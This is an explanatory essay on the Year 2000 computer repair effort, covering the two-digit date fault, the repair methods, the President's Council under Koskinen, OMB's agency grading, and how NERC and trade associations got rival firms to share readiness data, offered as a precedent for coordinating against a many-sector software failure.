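# The Year 2000 computer repair effort as a precedent for coordinating against a software failure that strikes many sectors at once

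## What was the Year 2000 problem, and why could it strike everywhere at once?

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault in the way computers handled dates. Many programs kept only the last two digits of a year, so that 97 stood for 1997, and could not tell 2000 from 1900. The fault was present in tax and payroll systems, bank records, telephone exchanges, factory controls and hospital equipment, and much of it would take effect at the rollover, the change of date from 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000. In the late 1990s governments, regulators and firms spent an estimated hundreds of billions of dollars on remediation, which meant finding the systems that contained the fault, repairing or replacing them, and testing them. The rollover then passed with scattered failures and no general breakdown, and people have argued ever since about whether the work averted a disaster or the danger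 was overstated. Anyone planning for a software failure across many sectors at once, such as a sudden failure of AI systems, can learn from this effort, but they may not know the date of the failure in advance, as everyone did in the 1990s.

### Why programmers left out the century

Programmers stored years as two digits to save space, which was expensive. In the 1960s data often sat on punched cards with 80 columns. A date with a two-digit year took six columns, and writing out the century would have taken two more. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas 2017), a lecture by a software engineer who had led Deloitte's international Y2K consulting, calls the two-digit year a sensible decision for its time. Thomas also repeats a report that Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1998 that he was one of the culprits. By this account, Greenspan had written such programs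 in the 1960s and 1970s, had been proud of saving space by leaving out the 19, and had never imagined that anyone would still be running them decades later.

Programmers kept using two-digit years even after memory became cheap. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999) attributes this largely to compatibility. New machines and programs had to exchange data with old ones, and it took extra effort to write a system that accepted four-digit years and still worked with two-digit systems. Old equipment that experts had expected to disappear also remained in use under layers of updates. *The Year 2000 Computer Problem* (Nunno, 1999), a briefing for Congress, reports that even many recently built systems used two-digit years as of April 1999.

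### What the missing century does to a calculation

For example, a program running in 2000 might calculate the age of a bank loan made in 1998 by subtracting the year it began from the current year. With four-digit years, the answer is 2000 − 1998 = 2 years. With two-digit years, it is 00 − 98 = −98 years. If the loan is for $1,000 at 5 per cent simple interest, the borrower owes $100 in interest for the two years, but the faulty program calculates −$4,900, as if the bank owed the borrower.

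How the program responds depends on whether the programmer allowed for an impossible value. It may stop. Thomas reports that when a Swedish nuclear utility set the clocks of its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000 in a mid-1998 test, the computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down.

A program may also keep running and produce a wrong answer that looks right. *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that systems tracking student loans might list an unpaid loan as paid off. Such an error is harder to catch than a crash because nothing on the screen shows it.

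Errors could also spread from one system to another. Nunno pointed out that even a fully repaired database could take in false data from a partner's unrepaired system. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) records a small case at the rollover, when a weather display system used in American aviation began sending out data with the year 2010, rejected incoming data from the National Weather Service, and failed to update 13 flight service stations properly.

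The problem affected comparing and sorting dates as well as subtracting them. Programs compare dates to check whether a card or a drug has expired, and sorting by two-digit years puts 00 ahead of 99. In the late 1980s, the story goes, the British retailer Marks and Spencer turned away a delivery of tinned meat because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. The ambiguity could also cause errors that had nothing to do with the year 2000. In 1992 a school in Winona, in the United States, invited 104-year-old Mary Bandar to join a class for four-year-olds, because her birth year was recorded as 88 and 92 − 88 = 4.

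### Common-mode and cascading failure

The Year 2000 problem differed from other software errors, as Thomas puts it, because it could make very many systems fail at the same time. Engineers call the failure of many separate systems from one shared cause a common-mode failure. The systems need not be connected. A payroll program in Ohio and a pump controller in Norway could both go wrong on the same night because their programmers had independently left the century out of dates.

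A date fault undermines the usual protection, which is to keep a spare. Suppose a controller has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, and an identical controller stands ready to take over. If the two fail independently, the chance of losing both on the same day is one in a million. But a date fault affects both at once, because they run the same code and their clocks reach midnight together. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (IYCC), a small body that linked national coordinators under United Nations auspices, made this point in 1999 about programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery. "Redundancy is no help here," it wrote in a passage that Thomas quotes, because the redundant system has a similar design. A backup that doesn't depend on the date, such as a hand-operated valve, does help. Gary Gardner, chief information officer of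 the American Gas Association, told a Senate hearing in June 1998 that most local gas companies could fall back on manual controls.

For example, a related date fault struck an aluminium plant on 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year. The control software subtracted the number of days it had counted from 366 and got zero, but it accepted only positive numbers. The whole system shut down at once, damaging equipment and causing a long loss of production. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but staff there heard about the failure in time to switch to a manual override. By the IYCC's account, this saved millions of dollars.

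In a cascading failure, by contrast, a system can go down without any fault of its own because it depends on another that has failed. People worried most about electricity. Three separate grids supplied North America. The Senate Special Committee described each as working like a single machine, since a grid cannot store power and its controls must constantly match generation to use. Trouble at a plant in Maine could therefore affect Florida. The industry had set up its reliability council in 1968 in response to a cascading blackout that left almost 30 million people without power.

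*The Year 2000* (1998), a draft report by the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), traced the same chain of dependence between sectors. Telephone networks and computers needed electricity, computer cooling needed water, and factories that relied on just-in-time deliveries needed transport. Trade across borders depended on the weakest link in the supply chain. Electricity companies in turn relied on telephone, microwave and satellite links to manage their grids.

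Y2K threatened both kinds of failure, and each would have made the other worse. An ordinary blackout starts in one place, and neighbours whose systems still work can send power, repair crews and parts. A shared date fault could cause breakdowns in many places on the same night, leaving neighbours busy with their own repairs. According to an article in The Conversation, where academics write for the public, the scale of such failures would have made recovery difficult.

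Nobody could work out in advance how likely this was. The Senate committee knew of no comprehensive study of how many utilities would have to fail to endanger a whole grid, though some experts suspected that a very small share might be enough if they were in key locations. The committee still judged a complete grid failure and a prolonged blackout highly unlikely, and thought local or regional outages possible. It was judging an untested situation while the utilities were still partway through their repairs.

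### Business software and embedded systems

Business software was full of dates, such as birth dates, due dates, invoice dates and expiry dates, and their quantity made the repair difficult. According to GAO, a large government system might consist of tens or hundreds of programs, each with thousands to millions of lines of code, often poorly documented and in an obsolete language. A programmer could read the source code or search it for dates with a tool, but many organisations no longer had it. Computers run a translated form of a program, the object code, which nobody could turn back into the original source code. Thomas addressed 60 heads of information technology from a single large British group and found that none was confident that they could rebuild the group's key systems without introducing errors.

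An embedded system is a processor built into equipment such as a pump, a medical device or a power-plant control. Most of these chips never used a date, and the OECD estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent would fail, but at first nobody knew which ones. The Senate committee explained that checking the label was not enough, because chip makers mass-produced their chips without knowing what they would be used in, and many chips had a built-in clock. One circuit board might carry 20 to 50 chips from several makers. A vendor might also use different mixes of chips in two devices with the same name, model number and year, so a successful test on one did not show that the other would work.

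Dates also turned up in equipment where few people would have looked for them. Lifts keep dates for maintenance and alarms, and Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed. In mid-1997 Chrysler shut down its Sterling Heights assembly plant and set the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system let nobody in or out, and the time clocks stopped working, so the company could not have paid its staff.

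The two kinds of system sometimes overlapped. Factories used ordinary personal computers as controllers, and many of these had a clock chip that updated only the two-digit year and kept the century in a separate memory location, normally set to 19. Some of these machines went back to a date in 1980 when they started up after the rollover. Users could often fix this by setting the date once by hand. But one widely used version of the start-up software from 1994 and 1995 reset the clock to 1994 every time the computer started, so the owner had to replace the software or the computer.

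Organisations started work on embedded systems late. Gardner said the gas industry first saw Y2K as a matter for its computer departments and moved its main attention to embedded systems only in the two years before the hearing. In a spring 1998 survey of 49 gas companies, 73 per cent had been working on their software for two years or more. Only 37 per cent had been working on embedded processors for that long, and 29 per cent had been working on them for less than a year. Gardner estimated that finding and fixing the embedded systems could take a gas company 12 to 18 months, so one that began on the day he testified would have finished between June and December 1999.

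### How engineers repaired a two-digit date

The most thorough repair was to expand the year field to four digits. Programmers rewrote every program that read or wrote a date, converted the stored files, and agreed the change with everyone who exchanged data with them. This made the dates permanently unambiguous. Thomas considers it the best solution, but says it was costly and needed a lot of testing. OECD lists compression as an alternative where a longer field would not fit. The 16 bits that store two characters of text can instead hold all four digits of a year in a denser numerical code.

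Windowing was a cheaper repair that kept two-digit years in the data and added a rule with a cut-off, or pivot, to decide the century. With a pivot of 20, the years 00 to 19 mean 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 mean 1920 to 1999. The loan from 98 to 00 then runs from 1998 to 2000, so its age is two years. Programmers had to make many small local changes to apply the rule, and they could easily miss one. The rule also covers only a hundred years, so a pension system with a pivot of 20 would treat a member born in 1915 as born in 2015.

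Connected systems also needed the same pivot year. The Conversation describes a window in which 00 to 50 belong to the 2000s. If one firm used that window and its supplier used a pivot of 20, the firm's program would read 35 as 2035 and the supplier's would read it as 1935, even though both worked as intended. A fixed window also only postponed the fault, because it would eventually run out. Some programmers instead used a sliding window that moved with the current date.

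Some engineers left the program unchanged and set the clock back, usually by 28 years. Between 1901 and 2099 the calendar repeats every 28 years, because the seven-day week and the four-year leap-year cycle realign every 7 × 4 years. A machine set to 1972 in 2000 therefore got every weekday right and put 29 February in the right years. The engineers had to subtract 28 years from each date that went in and add 28 years to each date that came out.

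| Repair | Years in the loan calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 00 − 98 | −98 years |
| Date expansion | 2000 − 1998 | 2 years |
| Windowing, pivot 20 | 00 becomes 2000, 98 becomes 1998 | 2 years |
| Clock set back 28 years | 72 − 70 | 2 years |

Many organisations replaced the whole system instead. Thomas, who saw the work from the consultants' side, says that suppliers and consultants often recommended this because it earned them more. Most buyers added new features, the projects ran late, and testing was cut short to meet a fixed deadline. Chips with a two-digit year fixed in the hardware often had to be replaced.

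Because partners chose different repairs and finished at different times, they also needed what GAO called bridges and filters, small programs between two systems that converted incoming dates to the right form. It also helped to have a common definition of success. In January 1997 the British standards body BSI published four rules, which contracts and audit standards increasingly cited. No value of the current date may interrupt operation; date functions must behave the same before, during and after 2000; stored and exchanged dates must give the century either explicitly or by an unambiguous rule; and 2000 must count as a leap year. The third rule allows windowing, so a fully compliant system could still have a date after which its repair would stop working.

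### The five phases

None of these repairs was difficult in itself. GAO's guide said outright that the problem was not technically challenging and that the trouble lay in its size, and it treated the work as one very large project. It divided that project into five phases, which a committee of federal agencies had drawn up and which much of the private sector also adopted:

1. Awareness: define the problem, win the support of senior executives, and appoint a programme manager and team.
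2. Assessment: list every system, connect each one to the business it supports, decide which ones the organisation cannot do without, and start on contingency plans for keeping services running if computers fail.
3. Renovation: convert, replace or retire the systems, build the bridges and filters, and document every change.
4. Validation: test each program alone, then with its neighbours, then as a whole system with operational data, running the clock forwards and backwards on machines kept apart from daily work.
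5. Implementation: put the repaired systems into service, if necessary alongside the old ones for a time, and have the contingency plans ready.

Most of the effort went into checking the repairs. GAO expected validation to take more than a year and perhaps over half of the money, because repaired systems had to work with scores of other systems that engineers had also just changed, and because a repair could introduce new errors. It estimated that formal testing finds 80 to 90 per cent of software errors and that the rest come to light in use. GAO's guide therefore asked agencies to finish renovation by mid-1998 and the last tests by the autumn of 1999. Agencies were already behind at the end of August 1997, when only half of the 24 main departments and agencies had completed their assessment. The other twelve accounted for about 70 per cent of the expected federal cost.

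### Errors before and after 1 January 2000

Many systems had to be fixed before 2000 began. A faulty program failed when it first had to handle a date in 2000, and programs that dealt with expiry dates, forecasts or renewals did so years ahead. One insurer sent out renewals for cover running from 1996 to 1900. Visa found that about a tenth of card terminals could not handle cards expiring in 2000, and asked its member banks to stop issuing such cards for the time being. Some card terminals in Britain checked dates four working days ahead when they processed a sale, so they began to reject cards in the last days of December 1999. For this reason, according to the OECD, many experts wanted systems ready by the end of 1998.

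People also feared failures on several dates in 1999. Some programmers had used the year 99 to mark the last record in a file, or a row of nines to end a function, so 9 September 1999 (9/9/99) might cause errors. Many American states and foreign countries began their financial year 2000 during 1999. People also worried about 22 August 1999, when the Global Positioning System's clock was due to reset, although this had nothing to do with two-digit years.

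Other errors could appear only later. A program that ran at the end of each month or year would first process a date in 2000 at its next run. Leap day could also cause errors. A year divisible by 100 is not a leap year unless it is also divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year. Programmers who knew the rule for centuries but not the 400-year exception got this wrong, while those who thought every fourth year was a leap year got it right by luck. On 29 February 2000, Louisiana's system for checking eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, rejected the date as invalid and was out of service for about ten hours.

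## What could the President's Council do, and what could it not order?

The federal government started slowly, and at first each agency moved at its own pace. The Social Security Administration, which pays public pensions, began its repairs in 1989 because its long-range calculations ran past 1999. The Federal Housing Administration ran into the problem in 1993 while calculating debts over seven years. Agencies whose programs did not look so far ahead had no such warning. John Koskinen, who led the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, gave reporters this history in July 1998 (White House, *Press Briefing by John Koskinen*, 1998). When the administration set up its first interagency working group in 1995, it asked Social Security staff to lead the group because they already had years of experience.

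### The demand for a czar

Members of Congress wanted a "Y2K czar", one person in charge of the whole effort. On paper, Sally Katzen already had that job at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the budget and oversees the agencies, but she had many other duties there. Route Fifty's *Hill calls for 2000 czar* (1997) traces the idea of a single chief to Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York, who suggested it in the summer of 1996. In a Senate statement that Nuri (1998) reposted to a mailing list, the speaker, evidently Moynihan, recalls sending President Clinton a warning letter on 31 July 1996.

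A year later Stephen Horn and Constance Morella, who chaired two House subcommittees, made the same request. Morella said House leaders of both parties supported it because they were unhappy with OMB's scrutiny of the agencies. She and Horn also wanted Clinton to give a major speech on the problem. In October 1997, *The Rallying Cry of The Economist* (Moynihan, 1997) drew the Senate's attention to a magazine cover story. The magazine's editors thought much of the alarm was overstated, but they still considered the bug probably the worst problem the computing industry had faced and gave $52 billion as the lowest estimate of its cost.

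Senator Robert Bennett of Utah wrote to Clinton the next month. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which he later chaired, Bennett worried about a lack of national leadership. He proposed a czar to oversee federal repairs and start a joint effort with private firms. In January 1998 the White House announced that Katzen was leaving for another post. *White House Urged to Name Year 2000 Czar* (Munro and Wakeman, 1998) reported that House Republicans and industry officials saw this as an opportunity. The same month, GAO found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, had no central management for its Y2K work, no complete list of its critical systems and no schedule.

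### The order of February 1998

*Executive Order 13073* (Clinton, 1998) created the President's Council on 4 February 1998, under a Chair with the rank of Assistant to the President, a senior post on the White House staff. Clinton gave the job to Koskinen, who had been OMB's deputy director for management until July 1997. Each executive department had to send a representative with enough authority to commit the department's resources. The Chair and the director of OMB had to report jointly to the President at least once a quarter, and *Year 2000 Council Gets Thumbs-Up from Industry* (Washington Technology, 1998) described the Council as reporting directly to Clinton.

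The order gave the Chair four tasks:

- "oversee the activities of agencies" so that their systems would run smoothly through 2000;
- "act as chief spokesperson" for the executive branch at home and abroad;
- "provide policy coordination" between federal agencies and state, local and tribal governments;
- "promote appropriate Federal roles" in the private sector's work.

The executive order that created the Council did not give Koskinen, its Chair, the power to command a repair. Each agency head remained responsible for that agency's systems and had to give Y2K "the highest priority attention" and provide staff and information when Koskinen asked. The order required agencies only to "cooperate" with the private operators of banks, telephones, hospitals, transport and power. A president can direct his own departments by executive order but generally needs a statute to bind a private company,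 and this order concerned only the internal management of the executive branch.

Koskinen accepted these limits and did not ask for more power. He said that he would be a "coordinator, facilitator, and catalyst" with a relatively small staff, and that he would not take over work that agencies were already doing. Government Executive's *The Year 2000 Czar* (1998) reported that he would spend about half his time with outside groups. He could only persuade these groups. In July 1998 he told reporters that a Wells Fargo survey had found that half of the businesses that knew about the problem planned to do nothing. He had even less influence over foreign systems. If the Singapore stock exchange failed to open on 3 January 2000, he said, that would be an American problem too, but he had no authority over the exchange.

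Clinton gave his first speech on Y2K on the day of that briefing, a year after Horn and Morella had asked for one and before the White House's own computers were ready. Bennett, a Republican, called the speech superb, according to Route Fifty's *Sen. Bennett lauds Clinton's 'call to arms' for 2000* (1998).

### Convening, counting and grading

The Council worked mainly by bringing people together. By July 1998 Koskinen had met separately with the heads of 43 federal agencies. He was also attending the monthly senior management meetings of the six agencies that OMB considered furthest behind: the Departments of Defense, Education, Energy, Transportation, and Health and Human Services, and the Agency for International Development. His aim was to make sure the agencies put Y2K ahead of their other computer work, and he told reporters that he did not bring great new insights to these meetings.

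Postponing other work to make room for Year 2000 repairs was difficult because some of that work was required by law. Congress had just passed a reform of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, and several of its provisions required a lot of new programming. The head of the IRS asked Congress to postpone those provisions, and it agreed. The agency that ran Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, also had to put off changes under a budget law. The FAA postponed upgrades to its equipment. Koskinen could press for such delays, but he could not change a date that Congress had written into law.

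Koskinen worked with the states in a similar way. Federal and state officials listed every point where their computers exchanged data and began testing each one, and his staff tracked the results monthly. A successful exchange meant that the systems on both sides probably worked, so the tests gave federal officials their first hard evidence about the states' systems. The Council also held three summits with state coordinators and, on GAO's advice, set up more than 25 sector working groups in which federal agencies met with each industry's trade associations.

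OMB's tool was the quarterly report, which it required from the 24 largest departments and agencies starting on 15 May 1997. The reports covered mission-critical systems, meaning those that an agency could not do its core work without. In its second report, OMB began sorting the agencies into three tiers, with four in the lowest for showing too little evidence of progress, twelve in the middle and eight at the top. In early 1998 it brought forward the deadline for renovation from December to September 1998, and the deadline for putting repaired systems into service from November to March 1999. Later in 1998 it made the agencies in the two lower tiers report monthly.

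Counting the systems that were ready did not show whether a whole service would work. To pay a pension, for example, an office must register the applicant, a computer must process the claim and issue the payment, and a bank must clear it. Every federal system in that chain could pass its tests and the payment could still fail at a state office or a contractor. In April 1998 GAO recommended that the government set priorities across agencies, and on 26 March 1999 OMB named 42 high-impact programmes, including Medicare, food stamps and federal electric power. It later added a 43rd, the national database of crime records. According to GAO, each programme had a lead agency that identified all the partners it depended on, brought them together, checked that each had an adequate plan and helped those that did not. States ran ten of the programmes, and the Department of Agriculture's food service,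 for instance, hired a contractor to visit states and help with testing. OMB had taken eleven months to act on the recommendation, which left about nine months before the rollover.

Congressional committees held more than 100 hearings on Y2K within four years, beginning with one by Horn's subcommittee in April 1996. That year Horn also began publishing a report card that gave agencies letter grades. In April 1998 the Senate voted unanimously to create its special committee. The committee had no power to write legislation, so Senate leaders chose members who also sat on committees that did. Congress could also change the law and provide money, which Koskinen could not do.

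### How published grades moved agency heads

Most agency heads could not judge the state of their own software, and before Y2K many had left such matters to mid-level specialists. Letter grades and tiers summarized hundreds of technical reports in a form that a Cabinet secretary could understand and a journalist could use to compare departments. An agency in the lowest tier had to report more often, and Koskinen attended its management meetings. In 1998 Vice President Al Gore joined him in meeting the leaders of agencies that OMB thought were making too little progress. Horn or another committee chair could then question the same leaders in public about the poor results.

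The Department of Energy, which was in the lowest tier in mid-1998, told GAO afterwards that highly visible measures such as the report cards got senior managers' attention and motivated performance. This is firsthand evidence, but it is one department's recollection, and GAO said it had not assessed whether the lessons agencies submitted were valid.

The Department of Defense, also in the lowest tier, followed a similar course, though the cause is less clear. In August 1998 the Secretary of Defense ordered its leaders to treat Y2K as a major threat to military readiness, and the department later called this order the turning point. By its own account, senior leaders had realized that summer that the problem was the chief executive's responsibility. The timing is consistent with pressure from OMB and Koskinen, but the department did not credit them.

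### Money and staff

Koskinen had no fund of his own to hand out. In July 1998, agencies expected the federal repairs to cost about $5 billion from fiscal year 1996 to the end of 1999. Clinton had asked Congress for about $1 billion of this for fiscal year 1999, along with an emergency fund that could be used for Y2K.

The request then ran into a budget dispute. Some House subcommittees began moving the ordinary Y2K money into an emergency fund, and a group of conservative Republicans demanded equal cuts elsewhere to pay for it, according to Route Fifty's *President makes year 2000 stump speech* (1998). Koskinen said he did not mind where the money came from as long as enough arrived in time. Some agencies might miss their deadlines if they could not count on having it on 1 October, when the new financial year began.

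Congress approved $3.35 billion in emergency funds that October, with $2.25 billion for civilian agencies and $1.1 billion for Defense. This was about two-thirds of what agencies had estimated three months earlier for the whole job. Agencies had to apply to OMB, and Congress then had 15 days to consider each request OMB approved. Nunno notes that Congress did not give agencies more freedom to move their ordinary budgets around. The new fund was therefore the main way to pay for problems that came up late, and Koskinen said it helped greatly in the last 15 months. The Treasury, which includes the IRS, said it could not have made some critical systems ready without this money and the ability to shift its own resources.

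Agencies also needed programmers, many of whom could earn more elsewhere. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's central staffing agency, let agencies rehire retired employees for Y2K work without the usual cut in pay or pension. It also allowed retention payments of up to 25 per cent of salary for groups of staff likely to leave. The Treasury said the IRS overcame its staff shortage largely through such incentives.

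### What the 99.9 per cent counted

In May 1997 OMB reported that 21 per cent of the mission-critical systems at the 24 largest departments and agencies were compliant, and in December 1999 it reported that 99.9 per cent were. In November 1999, according to Route Fifty's *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* (1999), Koskinen said that fewer than ten such systems still needed repair. Most were in the Department of Defense, which had largely finished the corrections but still had to install them at bases and on ships, and one belonged to OMB.

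The agencies supplied the figures and OMB compiled them. Others checked parts of the work. Defense's inspector general and the armed services' internal auditors issued more than 200 reports on the department's progress. Many agencies paid outside contractors to check repairs made by others, and the head of the Medicare agency said these contractors and its parent department's auditors had found problems. GAO examined individual agencies and found serious faults at several. But these checks covered particular agencies and systems, and GAO cites OMB as the source of the two government-wide percentages.

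Agencies also decided which of their systems were mission-critical. In *Year 2000 Recession?*, Edward Yardeni (1998), then chief economist at the investment bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell, pointed out that managers under pressure to show progress could reclassify a late system as noncritical. If an agency had repaired 60 of its 100 critical systems and took 20 of the unfinished ones off the list, its completion rate would rise from 60 to 75 per cent without any further repairs. Yardeni was more worried about the systems left off the list, because a system that one agency could do without might be vital to somebody else.

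The percentages alone do not show how much of the rise came from reclassification, but reclassification cannot have been the main reason for the calm that followed. If agencies had hidden many broken systems this way, many services would have failed in January 2000, and GAO found that most of the federal errors were minor. That finding also relied on agencies' own reports, although a stopped benefit payment would have been hard to hide from the people waiting for it. The 99.9 per cent figure is therefore believable as a broad description of federal readiness, but it is too precise for a measure that agencies applied to their own work.

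### Was the Council too weak?

Within weeks of the Council's creation, Yardeni wrote that Koskinen lacked the authority to act decisively, and that the Council might do more harm than good by giving the impression that the government had the problem under control. He wanted a central "war room" and a second council to prepare national plans for failures in power, transport, banking and other services. He contrasted Washington with London, where ministers had set up two Cabinet committees. He put the chance of a severe global recession at 60 per cent, though he admitted that the number was not scientific.

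He was right about Koskinen's authority but understated the Council's remit. He wrote that Clinton had limited it to overseeing the executive branch, but the order also gave the Chair a part in dealings with states, foreign governments and private industry. His complaint about emergency planning was better founded. A year later, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found that national planning for Y2K failures was only beginning. The Federal Emergency Management Agency still had only draft plans, and there was no national strategy for keeping critical infrastructure running. In June 1999, *Executive Order 13127* (Clinton, 1999) added the Information Coordination Center, whose duties included helping to coordinate the restoration of critical systems.

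The recession did not come, but that does not settle whether the Council needed more power, because a weaker threat or good work by others would have had the same result. More power might not have helped much with federal systems, since a czar who took over an agency's repairs would still have depended on its programmers, who were often the only people who knew the old code. The lack of power mattered more with private firms, some of which would not even disclose how their repairs were going.

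GAO took a much more favourable view in September 2000. It called central leadership of the federal effort "invaluable" and credited Koskinen with a pivotal part in the success. GAO was well informed but not detached. It had recommended much of the Council's approach in April 1998. It drew its lessons partly from a meeting of 22 people, including Bennett, Horn, Morella, Koskinen and his executive director, and partly from documents that agencies and other participants had written about their own work. It was also using the Y2K experience to argue for a permanent chief information officer for the whole government. OMB opposed this, pointing out that the Council had dealt with a single issue for a limited time. The Council had already closed at the end of March 2000, as Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) reported.

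### Separating the Council's effect from the others

Besides the Council, GAO credited Congress, the agencies, the states and private firms, and thought that a failure by any of them could have disrupted critical services. It is hard to tell how much the Council itself added, because the record shows no change in federal progress that coincided only with the start of the Council's work.

| Time | Federal progress, as reported by OMB and GAO | New pressure or help since the previous row |
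|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21 per cent of critical systems compliant | Hearings, report cards, first quarterly report |
| Second report, 1997 | 4 of 24 agencies in the lowest tier, 8 in the highest | Tiers |
| Mid-1998 | 6 agencies in the lowest tier, about a third in the highest | The Council, earlier deadlines, the Senate committee, rehired retirees |
| March 1999 | 13 of the 24 agencies meet the deadline | Monthly reports, Koskinen at lagging agencies' meetings, emergency funds |
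| December 1999 | 99.9 per cent of critical systems compliant | High-impact programmes, required contingency plans |

The first three rows suggest that quarterly reports alone were not enough. After a year of reporting, more agencies were in the lowest tier, and the share in the highest had hardly changed. But the tiers measured each agency's progress against its schedule, which OMB had just shortened, so an agency could have repaired many systems that year and still dropped a tier.

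Most of the visible improvement came after mid-1998, once the Council was at work. By then agencies also had new money and staff, and Congress was more worried. Managers would probably have worked harder as 2000 approached, whoever was in charge. All the large departments faced these pressures at the same time, so there is no comparable group that worked without the Council.

The credit for the FAA's progress is hard to divide. When GAO published its damning review in January 1998, members of Congress were already warning that air traffic control would fail. The agency then set up a strong Y2K office, and Koskinen began attending meetings at its parent department. By September 1999 GAO judged the FAA's progress excellent. GAO presents the new office as a response to its recommendations, while Koskinen pointed to the FAA's decision to put Y2K first. Both explanations may be true. Social Security,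 by contrast, had made great progress before the Council, the report cards or the quarterly reports existed. Its managers already knew the problem was real because they had seen their own programs fail years before 2000.

Some of the decisions that helped can be traced to particular institutions. Congress postponed the tax provisions and voted the emergency money, OMB released it, and the personnel office brought back the retirees. The Council was responsible for Koskinen's visits to lagging agencies, but nobody measured what the visits achieved. The case that the Council made a separate contribution is stronger outside the federal government. Horn's grades covered only federal agencies, and OMB's reports went little further than federally funded state programmes. Neither Horn nor OMB graded private power companies, hospitals or banks, and Koskinen's job included getting them to work with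 the government and with one another.

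## How did sector groups get rival firms to share what they knew?

Many power companies, gas companies and factories used similar controllers, relays and pumps, which engineers at thousands of sites were testing at the same time. A company that found a faulty relay could have told every other owner of that model where to look first. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that firms were mostly not sharing such findings, although doing so could have saved them time on repairs and contingency plans.

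### Why firms kept quiet

The committee most often heard that firms kept quiet because they feared lawsuits and losing ground to competitors. A cautious lawyer could advise silence whether the news was good or bad. If a company told customers that its systems were ready and they then failed, the customers could sue over a false statement. If it admitted that it was behind, a plaintiff could later use the admission to show that it had known about the danger. If it told other firms that a supplier's controller had failed a test, the supplier could sue for the harm to its reputation. Some forecasters put the total cost of Y2K litigation above $1 trillion, compared with the consultancy Gartner Group's much-quoted estimate of $600 billion for repairing the world's computers.

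Antitrust law gave firms another reason not to share information. It forbids competitors to collude, and rivals who meet to compare suppliers and agree on how to deal with them can look like they are colluding. The electricity industry was also being restructured so that companies would compete for customers, and few wanted to be known as the one whose power might fail.

Around the time of its June 1998 hearing on utilities, the committee surveyed ten large companies, five in electricity and five in oil and gas. Seven reported legal or liability concerns. Only two had finished assessing their own systems, none had completed its contingency plans, and none could say how ready its suppliers and service providers were, although all ten said they would finish in time.

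### An agency and a trade association

The President's Council tried to get firms to share information through its sector working groups. Its executive director, Janet Abrams, described 25 groups drawn from 40 members, all senior federal officials, according to the Co-Intelligence Institute's *The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion*. These officials did not know how prepared thousands of private firms were, and in most sectors could not order them to say. The agency leading each group therefore turned to the industry's trade associations, which had membership lists, regular meetings and staff who understood the equipment. A firm could also give its figures to an association without handing them to an agency that might later fine it.

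In electric power, the Department of Energy worked with the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which the industry had set up after the blackout of the 1960s. In oil and gas, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission worked with trade associations, including the American Petroleum Institute and the American Gas Association. The commission published a diagram of the parts of the production and pipeline system that companies needed to check, and in September 1998 it published a survey showing that most of the industry's critical systems were still being inventoried and assessed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission belonged to NERC's electric power group and worked with the Nuclear Energy Institute, which wrote common guidance for reactor owners. For medical equipment, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Health and Human Services set up a shared clearinghouse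 in September 1998.

The Council then made the findings public. Press releases listed by the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion show that between January and March 1999 Koskinen commented on surveys or reports covering electric power, oil and gas, building systems, communications and hospitals. The Council also published general assessments of the country's readiness. The second, in April 1999, found progress in key sectors but much work still to do, and CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns* reported on the fourth and last when Clinton received it that November. A free telephone line for consumers with Year 2000 questions opened in January 1999 and had taken more than 100,000 calls by mid-April.

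### Electric power

The Department of Energy told the Senate that it had no authority to make electricity companies fix their systems. In May 1998 it wrote to NERC asking for an assessment of the industry by September and an assurance by July 1999 that the grids would work in 2000. NERC had no power to order repairs either, but power companies already coordinated the running of their grids through it. *Senate Hearing 106-44* (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, 1999) includes NERC's second report to the department, from January 1999, which explains how NERC's survey worked.

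Each month NERC sent a spreadsheet to about 200 organisations that owned, operated or monitored the high-voltage system. They entered the share of work they had completed on power stations, control centres, communications, substations and business software. NERC published the list of organisations that had replied and the combined results, but promised never to link a company's name to its answers. A company could therefore admit that it was behind without its customers or a plaintiff's lawyer finding out from NERC.

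Roughly 3,000 smaller companies distributed the power to homes and businesses, and four trade associations surveyed them on NERC's behalf. The American Public Power Association adjusted its questions to the size of the company, sending three pages to the 241 largest public systems, two pages to the next 539, and one page to those with fewer than 3,000 customer meters. It then followed up by telephone and heard from more than 98 per cent of them.

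Respondents to the survey reported whether systems were "Y2K ready", meaning suitable for continued use in 2000. This was less demanding than full compliance, which required every date to be right. A power station whose event log printed the wrong year could count as ready if it kept generating.

Companies shared technical findings through a separate programme at the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body. The programme focused on embedded systems and was open to companies in other industries. More than 100 companies joined, together accounting for over 74 per cent of the electricity consumed in North America. Testing methods also spread between industries, and many power producers adapted a procedure written by General Motors.

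By January 1999, more than a dozen utilities had tested over 40 generating units while they were producing power, by setting as many clocks as possible to critical dates at once. No fully repaired unit shut down because of a date fault. In a few other tests, engineers thought an unrepaired control system might have locked up and stopped its unit. The tests took a great deal of preparation and kept confirming what engineers had already found by testing components individually. NERC therefore wanted companies to pool their detailed results so that the industry could decide whether to run more tests like these.

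NERC also began to put pressure on companies that lagged. From early 1999 it planned closer supervision, including a notice to the chief executive, for any high-voltage organisation that:

- expected to miss the industry's deadlines of 31 May for repairs and testing and 30 June for readiness, without good reason;
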